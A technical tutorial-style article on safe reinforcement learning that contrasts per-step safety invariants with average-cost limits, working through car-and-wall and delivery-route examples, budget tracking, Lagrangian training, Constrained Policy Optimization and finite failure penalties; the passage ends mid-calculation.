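# Training learned policies to satisfy invariants instead of average cost limits

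## What it means for a learned policy to keep an invariant

A policy is a rule that maps the current state of a system to an action. Engineers have traditionally written such rules by hand for robots, vehicles and power grids. Increasingly, they train a neural network instead, because training can produce behaviour that nobody knows how to write down. However, a trained network is not guaranteed to avoid dangerous states, such as a collision or an unsafe voltage. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to provide that guarantee, using ideas from machine learning and control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems). Most of their methods limit the average harm a policy does, while others aim at an invariant, a condition that holds at every step of every run.

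### States, actions and rewards

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the length of the list is the state's dimension. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough, which makes two dimensions. At each time step t, the policy reads the state sₜ and picks an action aₜ, and the dynamics of the system, written f, produce the next state: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The states and actions of one run, in order, form a trajectory. Outside influences, such as gusts of wind, often affect the next state too. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) represents these influences, along with whatever the model of the system gets wrong, by a third input to f, the disturbance wₜ.

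Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Each step yields a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a run. The method suits problems where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where everyone knows what winning is but not which moves lead to it. The procedure does not mark any state as forbidden. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the dynamics, they write "none intrinsic".

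### Failure sets and invariants

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. The simplest invariant is that the state always lies outside this set. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples: a vehicle must always keep a minimum distance from obstacles, the voltage in a power grid must stay within a band, and a medical treatment planner must respect hard dose limits on the organs at risk.

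A safety margin g assigns each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) The invariant is then g(sₜ) ≥ 0 for every t, or equivalently, the smallest margin along the trajectory is at least zero. A single step with a negative margin violates the invariant, however large the margins at other steps are.

The more common formulation assigns a safety cost to each step, adds up the costs over a run, and limits the average of that sum over many runs. An average can hide a single unsafe step within a run. For example, a car that keeps 10 units from the vehicle in front for 99 steps and overlaps it by 1 unit on the hundredth has crashed, but its average distance is 9.89 units. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) argues that because a collision happens at a single time step,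 a car should keep its distance at every step rather than only on average. An average can also hide an unsafe run among safe ones, because 99 safe runs may keep it below the limit even if the hundredth ends in a crash. Better training does not fix this, since even a policy that solves the averaged problem optimally can violate the safety condition on individual trajectories, as *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out.

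### A car and a wall

A small example shows the difficulty. A car is d units from a wall and moves towards it at speed v, a whole number from 0 to 4. At each step the policy changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, staying within that range, and then d falls by the new speed. The policy fails if d drops below 0, so the car may touch the wall at d = 0. The safety margin is d. The reward might be the distance travelled, which favours driving fast.

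In the state d = 2, v = 3, the car has not failed and its margin is 2, but it can no longer avoid a crash. If it brakes as hard as it can, the speed drops to 2 and the distance to 0, and on the next step the speed drops to 1 and the distance to −1. If it holds its speed or accelerates, it crashes on the first step. From d = 3, v = 3, full braking gives distances of 1, 0 and 0, and the car stops at the wall without crashing.

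Checking the present state is therefore not enough, and neither is checking one step ahead. Suppose a supervisor blocks every action that would put the car through the wall on the next step, and otherwise lets it accelerate. Starting at rest from d = 10, the car reaches speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at distances of 9, 7, 4 and 0. Each of those actions passes the check. At d = 0 and v = 4 no action passes, since even braking leaves a speed of 3 and a distance of −3. The mistake was accelerating one step earlier, at d = 4 and v = 3, when braking would still have avoided the crash.

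Roboticists call a state like this an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. If an object's braking force has a fixed limit, its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so the lost region grows quickly with speed while the obstacle stays the same size. Lost states can also lie far from any visible danger. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave of branching corridors too tight to turn in. Every state inside the cave may be lost, along with the states outside from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that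 actions which break no rule now can lead to states where catastrophe is unavoidable.

In control theory, a controlled invariant set is a set of states in which every state offers at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The states in which the car stands still, with d ≥ 0 and v = 0, form such a set. The larger set of all states with d ≥ 0 does not, because every action from d = 0 and v = 2 leads out of it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a set forward invariant under a particular policy if that policy always picks an action that keeps the system in the set. This reduces a claim about endless trajectories to a claim about single steps. If the set contains no failure states and no single step of the policy leads out of it, a trajectory that starts in the set never reaches a failure state.

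Standing still forever is safe but earns no reward, so a useful policy needs as large a controlled invariant set as possible. It then gives up reward only where that is necessary for safety.

### Guarantees from weak to strong

The base version of the car is fully predictable. Once disturbances enter, "the policy keeps the invariant" can mean several things, and much confusion in the field comes from mixing them up. In rough order of strength, a designer can ask for:

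1. A limit on expected cost: the total safety cost of a run, averaged over runs, stays below a threshold.
2. A limit on the probability of failure per run: the chance that the state enters the failure set at any step is at most some small number δ.
3. Failure avoided almost surely: that chance is exactly zero.
4. Failure avoided under every allowed disturbance: no sequence of disturbances within known bounds, however unlikely or malicious, brings about a failure.

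Suppose the road is icy and each attempt to brake has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving the speed unchanged. A car at d = 5 and v = 1 brakes until it stops. It crashes only if the brakes slip six times in a row, a one in a million chance. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost is one millionth. The policy meets any sensible version of the first two guarantees but fails the last two.

Whether a limit on expected cost is stricter than a limit on the probability of failure depends on how the designer defines cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the probability of at least one unsafe step in a run cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 on that expected number therefore also caps the probability of failure at 0.01, so the expected-cost limit is stricter in this case. The bound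 no longer holds in the more common formulation, which discounts later costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that fails once in every run, at step 100, has an expected cost of about 0.37 and would satisfy a limit of 0.5.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety into three levels, in which a method encourages the policy to satisfy the constraints, satisfies them with some probability, or guarantees them. The second level applies the probability to each constraint at each time step, which is much weaker than applying the same probability to a whole run. If a policy is safe with probability 0.99 at each step, and violations are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 200 steps is about 87%.

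The difference between the third and fourth guarantees doesn't matter for the icy road, because any finite run of slips has some positive probability, so a policy that avoids failure almost surely must survive them all. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a related result for random disturbances whose distribution covers the whole allowed range. If the system has any chance of staying in a closed and bounded safe region forever, that region contains a set that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. The difference matters when the probability model leaves out an allowed disturbance. For example, if engineers list brake slip among the allowed disturbances but train and evaluate the car in a simulator that never produces it, the policy may avoid failure almost surely in the simulator and still crash on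 a real icy road.

The fourth guarantee also needs disturbances with a known bound. If wind gusts follow a bell curve, a gust of any size has some chance of occurring, and few policies can survive all of them. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) concludes that strict satisfaction at every step is impractical when the cost can follow an unbounded distribution, and aims for high probability instead. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints, even where they can be met, usually lead to lower reward than averaged ones. They also distinguish algorithms that are safe only once training has converged from those that aim to be safe during training as well. Readers therefore learn little from a report that states only that a method "satisfies the constraint". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot safety, calls for comparing methods under the same criterion,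 whether at each step or in expectation.

### Three approaches and what to ask of them

The first approach limits expected cost, which is the weakest guarantee. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which a policy maximises expected reward while keeping its average costs under fixed limits.

The second computes the viability kernel, which consists of all the states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. The kernel is the largest controlled invariant set outside the failure set, so a policy that stays inside it never fails. For the car, the kernel contains d = 3, v = 3 but not d = 2, v = 3.

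The third computes a reachability value function, which assigns each state the smallest safety margin along a trajectory from that state under the policy that best avoids failure. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable from that state. The remaining states form the kernel, and their values measure how close the trajectory comes to failure. A neural network can learn an approximation of this function.

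Even a strong guarantee, in terms of the four levels above, is of little use if nobody can compute it for a realistic system. Whether it can be computed depends largely on the number of state dimensions. The classical way to compute a reachability value function divides the state space into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six dimensions on standard hardware, unless the problem has special structure. Their model of a car on a race track has five, and its grid already has about 159 million points.

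Neural networks can handle far more dimensions than a grid, but Wang and colleagues warn that, because of approximation errors, a learned safety function has no guarantee until a separate step verifies it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method. They require the constraint to hold at every step, but they test the finished policy's safety by experiment because the networks that estimate safety are trained on data.

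## Writing a safety rule as an invariant

A safety rule usually starts in ordinary language, such as "don't hit anything" or "don't run out of fuel". To turn it into an invariant, an engineer has to choose a failure set, a safety margin, a time horizon, the disturbances to withstand, and the variables that make up the state. These choices determine which policies count as safe, and any proof of safety holds only for the rule as written.

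### The failure set and its margin

The failure set should contain only states that are failures in themselves. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI assistance for racing drivers, defines it as every state where the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. A state where the car is still on the track but going too fast for the next bend is not in the set. The engineer doesn't have to list such states, because the failure set and the dynamics determine them.

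The margin g describes the failure set with a number, and the margins of simple rules can be combined to express complicated ones. If two conditions must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of their two margins. If either condition is enough, the combined margin is the larger of the two. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) describes flat-sided obstacles this way. A robot is outside a rectangular crate if it is beyond at least one of the four sides, so the margin for one crate is the largest of four signed distances. The robot must be outside every crate, so the overall margin is the smallest of the crates' margins. A robot 3 metres to the right of one crate and 1 metre in front of another has a margin of 1.

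Many margins describe the same failure set. For the car and the wall, a function equal to 1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it gives the same invariant as the distance d. But its value stays at 1 as the car nears the wall, which leaves a neural network little to learn from. *Safety with Agency* requires g to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that between any two states g changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This rules out the function that jumps from 1 to −1 but allows the distance to the nearest obstacle. When a rule mixes units, the margin also depends on how they are scaled. If a robot must stay clear of walls and keep its motor cool, someone has to decide how many degrees count for as much as a metre. That choice doesn't change the failure set, but it affects which danger looks closer.

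### The horizon and the disturbances

The car that accelerates from rest at d = 10 satisfies the invariant over a horizon of four steps and crashes on the fifth. A finite horizon suits a task that ends. If the system keeps running afterwards, the engineer needs either an infinite horizon or an extra condition on the last state, such as the car being stopped.

The engineer also decides which disturbances the policy must withstand. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives bounded outside forces and errors in the model as typical choices. These disturbances and the assumptions about the dynamics make up the operational design domain, the conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines the safe set relative to this domain, as the set of states from which some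 policy avoids failure for all time under every allowed disturbance. *Safety with Agency* compares the domain to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers, since the domain specifies when the robot must be safe.

Allowing more disturbances shrinks the safe set. The table gives the distance the car needs to stop without crashing, where a slip is one step in which braking does not change the speed.

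| Brake slips allowed | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| One per run | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Any number | never safe | never safe | never safe | never safe |

If the brakes can slip at every step, only a car at rest is safe, so a policy that satisfies the invariant never moves the car. To get a useful policy, an engineer has to assume that some disturbances won't happen, and needs grounds for that assumption.

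### Turning a rule about history into a rule about states

With "one slip per run", the state also has to include the number of slips left, because distance and speed alone don't determine whether the car is safe. At d = 3 and v = 3, the car is safe if the slip has already happened and not safe if it is still to come.

Many safety rules refer to the past in this way. A motor may overheat for at most ten minutes a day, or a robot must stop within five steps of an alarm. The remedy is to add a variable, such as a running total or a timer, that records the history needed to check the rule. This works if each new value can be computed from the old one and the latest step. A rule with no deadline, such as "return to the charger eventually", cannot become an invariant because no single state breaks it, but adding a deadline makes this possible.

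Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, work this out for a rule that allows at most Δ units of damage per run, almost surely. Each step does either 0 or 1 unit of damage, written D. They add the remaining budget K to the state. It starts at K₀ = Δ and changes by

Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

The rule about the whole run is now the invariant Kₜ ≥ 0, and K itself can serve as the safety margin.

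They prove by example that a policy without this variable can be inadequate. The example has a single state and two actions. Going left earns 1 unit of reward, does 1 unit of damage and leads back to the same state. Going right ends the run. The best safe behaviour is to go left Δ times and then right, which earns Δ. A policy that reads only the original state always gets the same input, so it must go left with the same probability p each time. If p is above zero, the policy has probability p^(Δ+1) of going left Δ + 1 times in a row and breaking the rule. The only safe choice is p = 0, which earns nothing. Training cannot fix this, because the policy lacks the information it needs. With K in the state, policies that read only the current state can earn as much as policies that remember the entire history.

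How much budget does an action need? Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget k\*(s, a) as the smallest remaining budget with which the policy can take action a in state s and still be certain of keeping the rule. It satisfies

k\*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ 1(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k\*(s′, a′) ],

where 1(s, a, s′) equals 1 if the move from s to s′ can do damage, and 0 otherwise. The maximum assumes the worst outcome that has any chance of happening, and the minimum assumes that the policy then picks the best action. To solve the equation, the algorithm sets every k\* to 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until nothing changes. It has to start from 0, since adding the same constant to every value of a solution gives another solution. In the example, the first pass gives 1 for left and 0 for right, and further passes change nothing. A policy keeps the rule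 exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds K. Here it may go left while K is at least 1 and must go right once K reaches 0.

The recursion depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so an algorithm can learn it from fairly few samples. Suppose every possible outcome has probability at least μ. Castellano and colleagues show that (1/μ) · ln(2|S|²|A|/δ) samples of each state-action pair, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, are enough to observe every possible outcome with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 318 samples per pair. If the rarest outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the number rises to about 16 million, which matters because rare outcomes are often the dangerous ones.

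### The same average with a budget of 5

Castellano and colleagues use the example to compare the invariant with a limit on average damage. With Δ = 5, the policy that tracks its budget goes left five times in every run and then stops, so it earns 5 and does 5 units of damage.

If a limit of 5 on expected damage replaces the rule, a policy that reads only the original state can go left with probability p. It then does p/(1 − p) units of damage on average, which equals 5 when p = 5/6. At that probability, the policy also earns 5 on average, so it is optimal under the limit. But it stops immediately in one run out of six, and it does more than 5 units of damage whenever it goes left six times in a row, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. In about 13% of runs, it does more than 10 units.

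In a second version, going left does damage only 60% of the time. The policy that tracks its budget now keeps going left until it has taken 5 units of damage, so it never earns less than 5 and averages about 8.3. The average-limited policy earns the same average reward but still exceeds 5 units of damage in a third of runs. Keeping the invariant doesn't reduce the average reward in either version, although it usually does elsewhere.

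*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) extends the idea to costs of any size, including negative ones. In its example, the cost of a road is the fuel used, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and a filling station has a negative cost. The total must stay within the budget at every step, because a car that runs out of fuel cannot reach the next station. McMahan and Zhu show that it is again enough to add the running total to the state. However, finding the best policy becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, because the task includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the number of different totals that can arise, and it disappears if the costs have low enough precision.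 McMahan and Zhu also give efficient methods that may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount.

### The remaining budget as a network input

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies budget tracking to neural policies. It gives the network the remaining budget as an extra input and, once the budget falls below zero, replaces the reward at each step with a fixed penalty n. A wrapper around the simulator makes both changes, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

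If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected total would keep the rule almost surely. A network cannot train on infinite values, so the method uses a finite penalty, n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. For any particular n, though, a policy may still achieve a better expected total by taking a small risk of breaking the rule. On a double-pendulum balancing task, fewer runs broke the rule as n went from 0 to 100, but violations became more frequent at 10,000 and above, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

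They trained each policy from five random starting points and tested each result on 100 runs. On a simpler pendulum task, no run went over budget with any of three training algorithms, while some runs did with methods that limit average cost, including Lagrangian training. Even with no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot with about 50 inputs drives to a goal past hazards, a few runs broke the rule. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. When the researchers removed the budget input on the double pendulum, the policy became overcautious and left much of its budget unused, as the one-state example suggests.

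Later results for Sauté RL are less favourable. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026), its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on 6 of 16 navigation tasks. The paper points out that a flat penalty is the same for small and huge violations, so the policy learns little from them.

Another experiment tested whether the budget input is enough by itself. On one driving task, a policy without the input, trained to keep its average cost below 25, went over 25 in 29% of runs. With the input and the same average limit, the policy went over in 33% of runs. Adding the input and penalising only the cost above 25 reduced this to 0.7%, but the return fell from about 37 to 30. The input makes it possible to keep the rule, but the training objective also has to penalise breaking it. Even with both changes, the rule was not an invariant, because the policy still broke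 it in some runs.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead computes which pairs of state and remaining budget are still feasible and removes actions that lead to infeasible pairs, much as the minimal budget does in the small example.

### When no invariant can be kept

Some systems have no safe states. Unbounded noise, such as gusts that follow a bell curve, can cause this. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) notes that no set is forward invariant in general under such noise. Bounding the noise does not always help. If no set inside the safe region is invariant under every allowed disturbance, the result from *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* implies that the system eventually leaves the region with probability one.

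One option is to assume a bound that the noise rarely exceeds. Normally distributed noise exceeds five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million steps. If the bound is set there and runs last 1,000 steps, the noise exceeds it in roughly one run in 1,700, and the invariant is not guaranteed to hold in those runs. Over a million steps, the chance that the noise exceeds the bound at least once is about 44%.

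The other way is to limit the probability of failure over a finite horizon. Teuwen and colleagues call the chance of leaving the safe set within N steps the N-step exit probability. To keep it below ε, it is enough that at every safe state the policy picks an action whose chance of leaving the set on the next step is at most

δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N).

For ε = 0.05, δ is about one in 2,000 when N = 100 and about one in 20,000 when N = 1,000. The allowance per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, so the horizon has to be finite.

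However, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that the probability of failure over all time can be small even with unbounded noise, if the system settles toward a target. Suppose the average squared distance from the target halves at every step, and failure requires a squared distance 100 times the initial one. The chance of failure at step t is then at most 0.01 × 0.5ᵗ. Adding these up over all steps, the chance of ever failing is at most 0.02. The noise has to fade as the system approaches the target, so this result doesn't cover a drone in steady gusts.

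### Mistakes in the rule

A policy can keep a badly written invariant perfectly and still cause the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

The invariant covers only the moments when the policy acts. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and acts every 0.1 seconds moves 1 metre between steps, so it can hit a post 20 centimetres wide even though no recorded state is in the failure set. Requiring a Lipschitz margin of 0.5 metres at each step keeps the drone clear of the post between steps too. Every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a recorded state, and the distance to the post changes by at most 0.5 metres in that time.

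Often the policy cannot observe the true state. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) handles this by defining the failure set over observation histories, so that any history consistent with a failure state counts as a failure. If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 unit, a single reading below 1 is consistent with a crash, so the policy has to keep the reading at 1 or more unless earlier readings rule a crash out. This only works if the sensor error is bounded. The paper lists perception among the assumptions behind the guarantee, so the guarantee no longer applies if the camera misses a pedestrian altogether.

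The hardest mistake to detect is a failure set that leaves out part of what its author meant. If the set contains only collisions with things ahead, a car that stops dead on a motorway satisfies the invariant, even if another car hits it from behind. No proof will reveal the omission, because it takes the failure set as given. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include having the right objective in their definition of safe reinforcement learning, and quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that a machine's purpose must be one "which we really desire". Omissions are a worse problem in rules about text, because the forbidden states are much harder to describe.

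When a rule allows more unsafe behavior, trained policies tend to show more of it. In one task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate budgets for the three parts of the safety cost, which were entering hazard zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion. When they raised only the hazard budget from 0 to 25, the hazard cost rose from 2.7 to 5.9. Raising only the budget for setting vases in motion increased that cost from 1.7 to 5.2.

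## Limits on expected cost and when they are enough

A limit on average harm works with standard training algorithms and with neural policies that take a hundred or more inputs, and it suits some kinds of harm well. But for crashes, any limit above zero allows a steady rate of failure, and a limit of exactly zero makes training much harder.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard discounted form. If cₜ is the cost at step t, the expected cost of a policy π is

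C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where E denotes the average over the trajectories that π produces and the discount factor γ is below 1. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with C(π) ≤ d. For safety, the cost is usually 1 at each step in the failure set and 0 elsewhere.

Discounting gives almost no weight to harm that happens late. In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) argue that this favours policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They instead limit the long-run average cost, which is the expected total cost over N steps divided by N, as N grows without bound. A machine that wears by 1 unit every 50 steps has a long-run average cost of 0.02 per step, with late wear counting as much as early wear.

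One-off events don't affect the long-run average. A single crash adds 1 to the total, so over N steps it adds 1/N to the average, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Agnihotri and colleagues also assume that the system can get from any state to any other, which excludes crashes that permanently end the run.

If there are few states and actions and the probabilities are known, linear programming finds the optimal policy under a limit on expected cost. That policy may have to choose its actions at random, which is never necessary without the limit.

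### A slow route and a fast route

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The slow route earns a reward of 10 and never causes a crash. The fast route earns 20 but causes a crash half the time. The engineer sets a limit of 0.05 expected crashes per run.

If the policy takes the fast route with probability q, it earns 10 + 10q on average and has 0.5q expected crashes. The limit allows q up to 0.1, so the optimal policy takes the fast route in 10% of runs and earns 11 on average. In 1,000 runs, it takes the fast route about 100 times and crashes about 50 times, even though a safe route was available every time. A policy that kept the invariant would always take the slow route and earn 10 per run. Over 1,000 runs, the policy trained with the limit earns about 1,000 more units of reward than this safe policy, or 20 units for each crash.

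A limit on expected cost restricts how many individual runs can have very high costs. If costs are never negative, at most a tenth of runs can cost ten times the limit or more, because a larger share would push the average over the limit. With a limit of 25, a common choice in benchmarks, up to 10% of runs can cost 250.

### Lagrangian training

The most common way to train a neural policy under such a limit is to put a price on cost. The price is a number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, and the policy maximises

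reward − λ · (C(π) − d).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate C(π) by averaging the cost over the runs.
3. Adjust the network to increase its reward minus λ times its cost, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
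4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Many researchers use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the third step and call the combination PPO-Lagrangian. The theory behind the method requires the policy to learn much faster than the multiplier changes.

The fast route scores 20 − 0.5λ and the slow route scores 10, so they tie at λ = 20. The best policy always takes the fast route when λ is below 20, crashing in half of its runs, and always takes the slow route when λ is above 20. At exactly 20, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the training objective doesn't favor the 10% that the limit calls for.

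Training can therefore swing between the two routes. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1, and each update finds the best policy for the current λ. The first 45 policies always take the fast route, and each raises λ by 0.45, bringing it to 20.25. The next policies take the slow route, and each lowers λ by only 0.05, so nine slow policies undo one fast one. In the long run, about one policy in ten is fast, and the expected cost averaged over these policies meets the limit. But the engineer deploys only one policy, which either crashes in half of its runs or never uses the fast route.

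A real network changes more gradually, but violations during training are still common. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains that the multiplier λ may favour an unsafe policy at any point in training, even though its updates push towards a safe one. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a simulated four-legged robot. It stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

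Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the swings to the multiplier's update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it becomes large only after many violations have occurred, and stays large after they stop. They add one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. Engineers call this combination a PID controller and use it in devices such as cruise control. Stooke and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on Safety Gym. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside influences on the cost, and shows that the original and PID updates can be written as special cases of its own update.

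A larger comparison found that no method was consistently best. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the original update, the PID update and a fixed multiplier chosen in advance for each limit. They carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark, with two cost limits per task. Of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost met the limit in 12 with the original update and in 9 with each of the other two methods. They tested only one configuration of the PID update, which left out the term for rising cost, so a better-tuned version might do better.

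Costs also vary widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, the PID update gave an average cost of 24.85 across ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.39. If the results follow a bell curve, nearly half of the trained policies exceed the limit, even when each policy's cost is averaged over many episodes. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

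### Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian training aims to satisfy the limit at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) also tries to keep every policy during training close to satisfying it. CPO changes the policy only slightly at each step, and predicts how each change will affect expected cost before making it.

At each update, CPO runs the current policy and estimates how each action affects later reward and cost. It then considers only policies in a trust region, meaning those whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average, as measured by KL divergence. CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d. The predictions use the states that the current policy visited, so they are reliable only while the new policy visits similar ones.

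For a neural network, even this smaller problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations. It computes the multiplier from scratch at each update, whereas Lagrangian training adjusts the old one. If the predicted cost after the proposed step exceeds the limit, the algorithm shortens the step. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, it takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

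The theorem behind CPO bounds how far one exact update can exceed the limit:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so ε has to be below about 0.0007 to keep the bound within 1 unit of the limit. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. For typical settings, then, the theorem shows why small steps help but gives little information about the actual cost. Agnihotri and colleagues show that the bound becomes uninformative for long-run averages, where γ approaches 1. They derive another bound that depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

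Even a tight bound would apply only to expected cost. In the two-route example, a policy that goes fast in 10% of runs meets the limit exactly, so a perfect version of CPO could learn that policy and crash about 50 times in 1,000 runs.

In experiments, CPO kept the average cost near the limit for a point-like robot with 9 state dimensions, the four-legged robot with 32 and a humanoid with 102. Lagrangian training often exceeded the limit or stayed well below it. For most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also added a margin by including in the cost the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Their learning curves average over five or ten training runs and do not show how often single episodes exceeded the limit.

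*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the same kind of trust region for limits that should hold at every step with high probability. It also needs a recovery step and shortened updates, because approximation errors can still cause violations.

### A limit of exactly zero

If the cost is never negative and is positive at every step in the failure set, setting the limit d to 0 turns it into an invariant. The expected cost can then be zero only if every cost is zero with probability 1, so a policy that meets the limit avoids failure with probability 1. This still holds with discounting, because γᵗ shrinks but never reaches zero. A limit of zero on the long-run average cost does not rule out failure, because that average can be zero even after a crash.

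A zero limit is simpler than a positive one in one respect. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem becomes an ordinary unconstrained one if the policy may choose only actions that keep the system inside the viability kernel. The best policy then doesn't need to choose at random. However, the policy has to learn where the kernel ends, and Lagrangian training is poorly suited to this.

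Failures become too rare to learn from as the policy improves. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs and each update uses 100 runs, about 99 in 100 updates contain no failure. Those updates give the network no information about how to avoid the remaining failures.

The multiplier also can't fall when the cost limit is zero. Each update adds η(C(π) − 0), which is never negative, so every failure early in training raises the multiplier permanently. It may end up so large that the policy avoids anything near danger, or that numerical errors dominate.

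When the limit on expected cost is zero, there may also be no finite penalty weight that enforces it. Standard optimisation theory guarantees such a weight when some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, but no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Engineers often skip the multiplier and subtract a fixed penalty p from the reward whenever the system fails. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for deterministic dynamics, there is a finite threshold p\* such that if p is above p\*, every optimal policy is safe from every state in the viability kernel. Each of these policies also earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

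The theorem also assumes that the reward is bounded and that the system fails within some fixed number of steps T after leaving the kernel. A policy that leaves can therefore gain only a limited amount of reward before it fails, and the discounted penalty for failing is at least pγᵀ. When pγᵀ exceeds the largest possible gain, a policy can never increase its return by leaving the kernel.

For the car and the wall, the threshold is easy to calculate. The reward per step is the distance travelled, between 0 and 4. The longest that the car can put off an unavoidable crash is 3 steps, starting from d = 5 and v = 4. With γ = 0.9, the formula of Massiani and colleagues becomes

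p\* = [4 · (1 − 0.9⁴)/(1 − 0.9) + 4/0.9] / 0.9³ ≈ 25.

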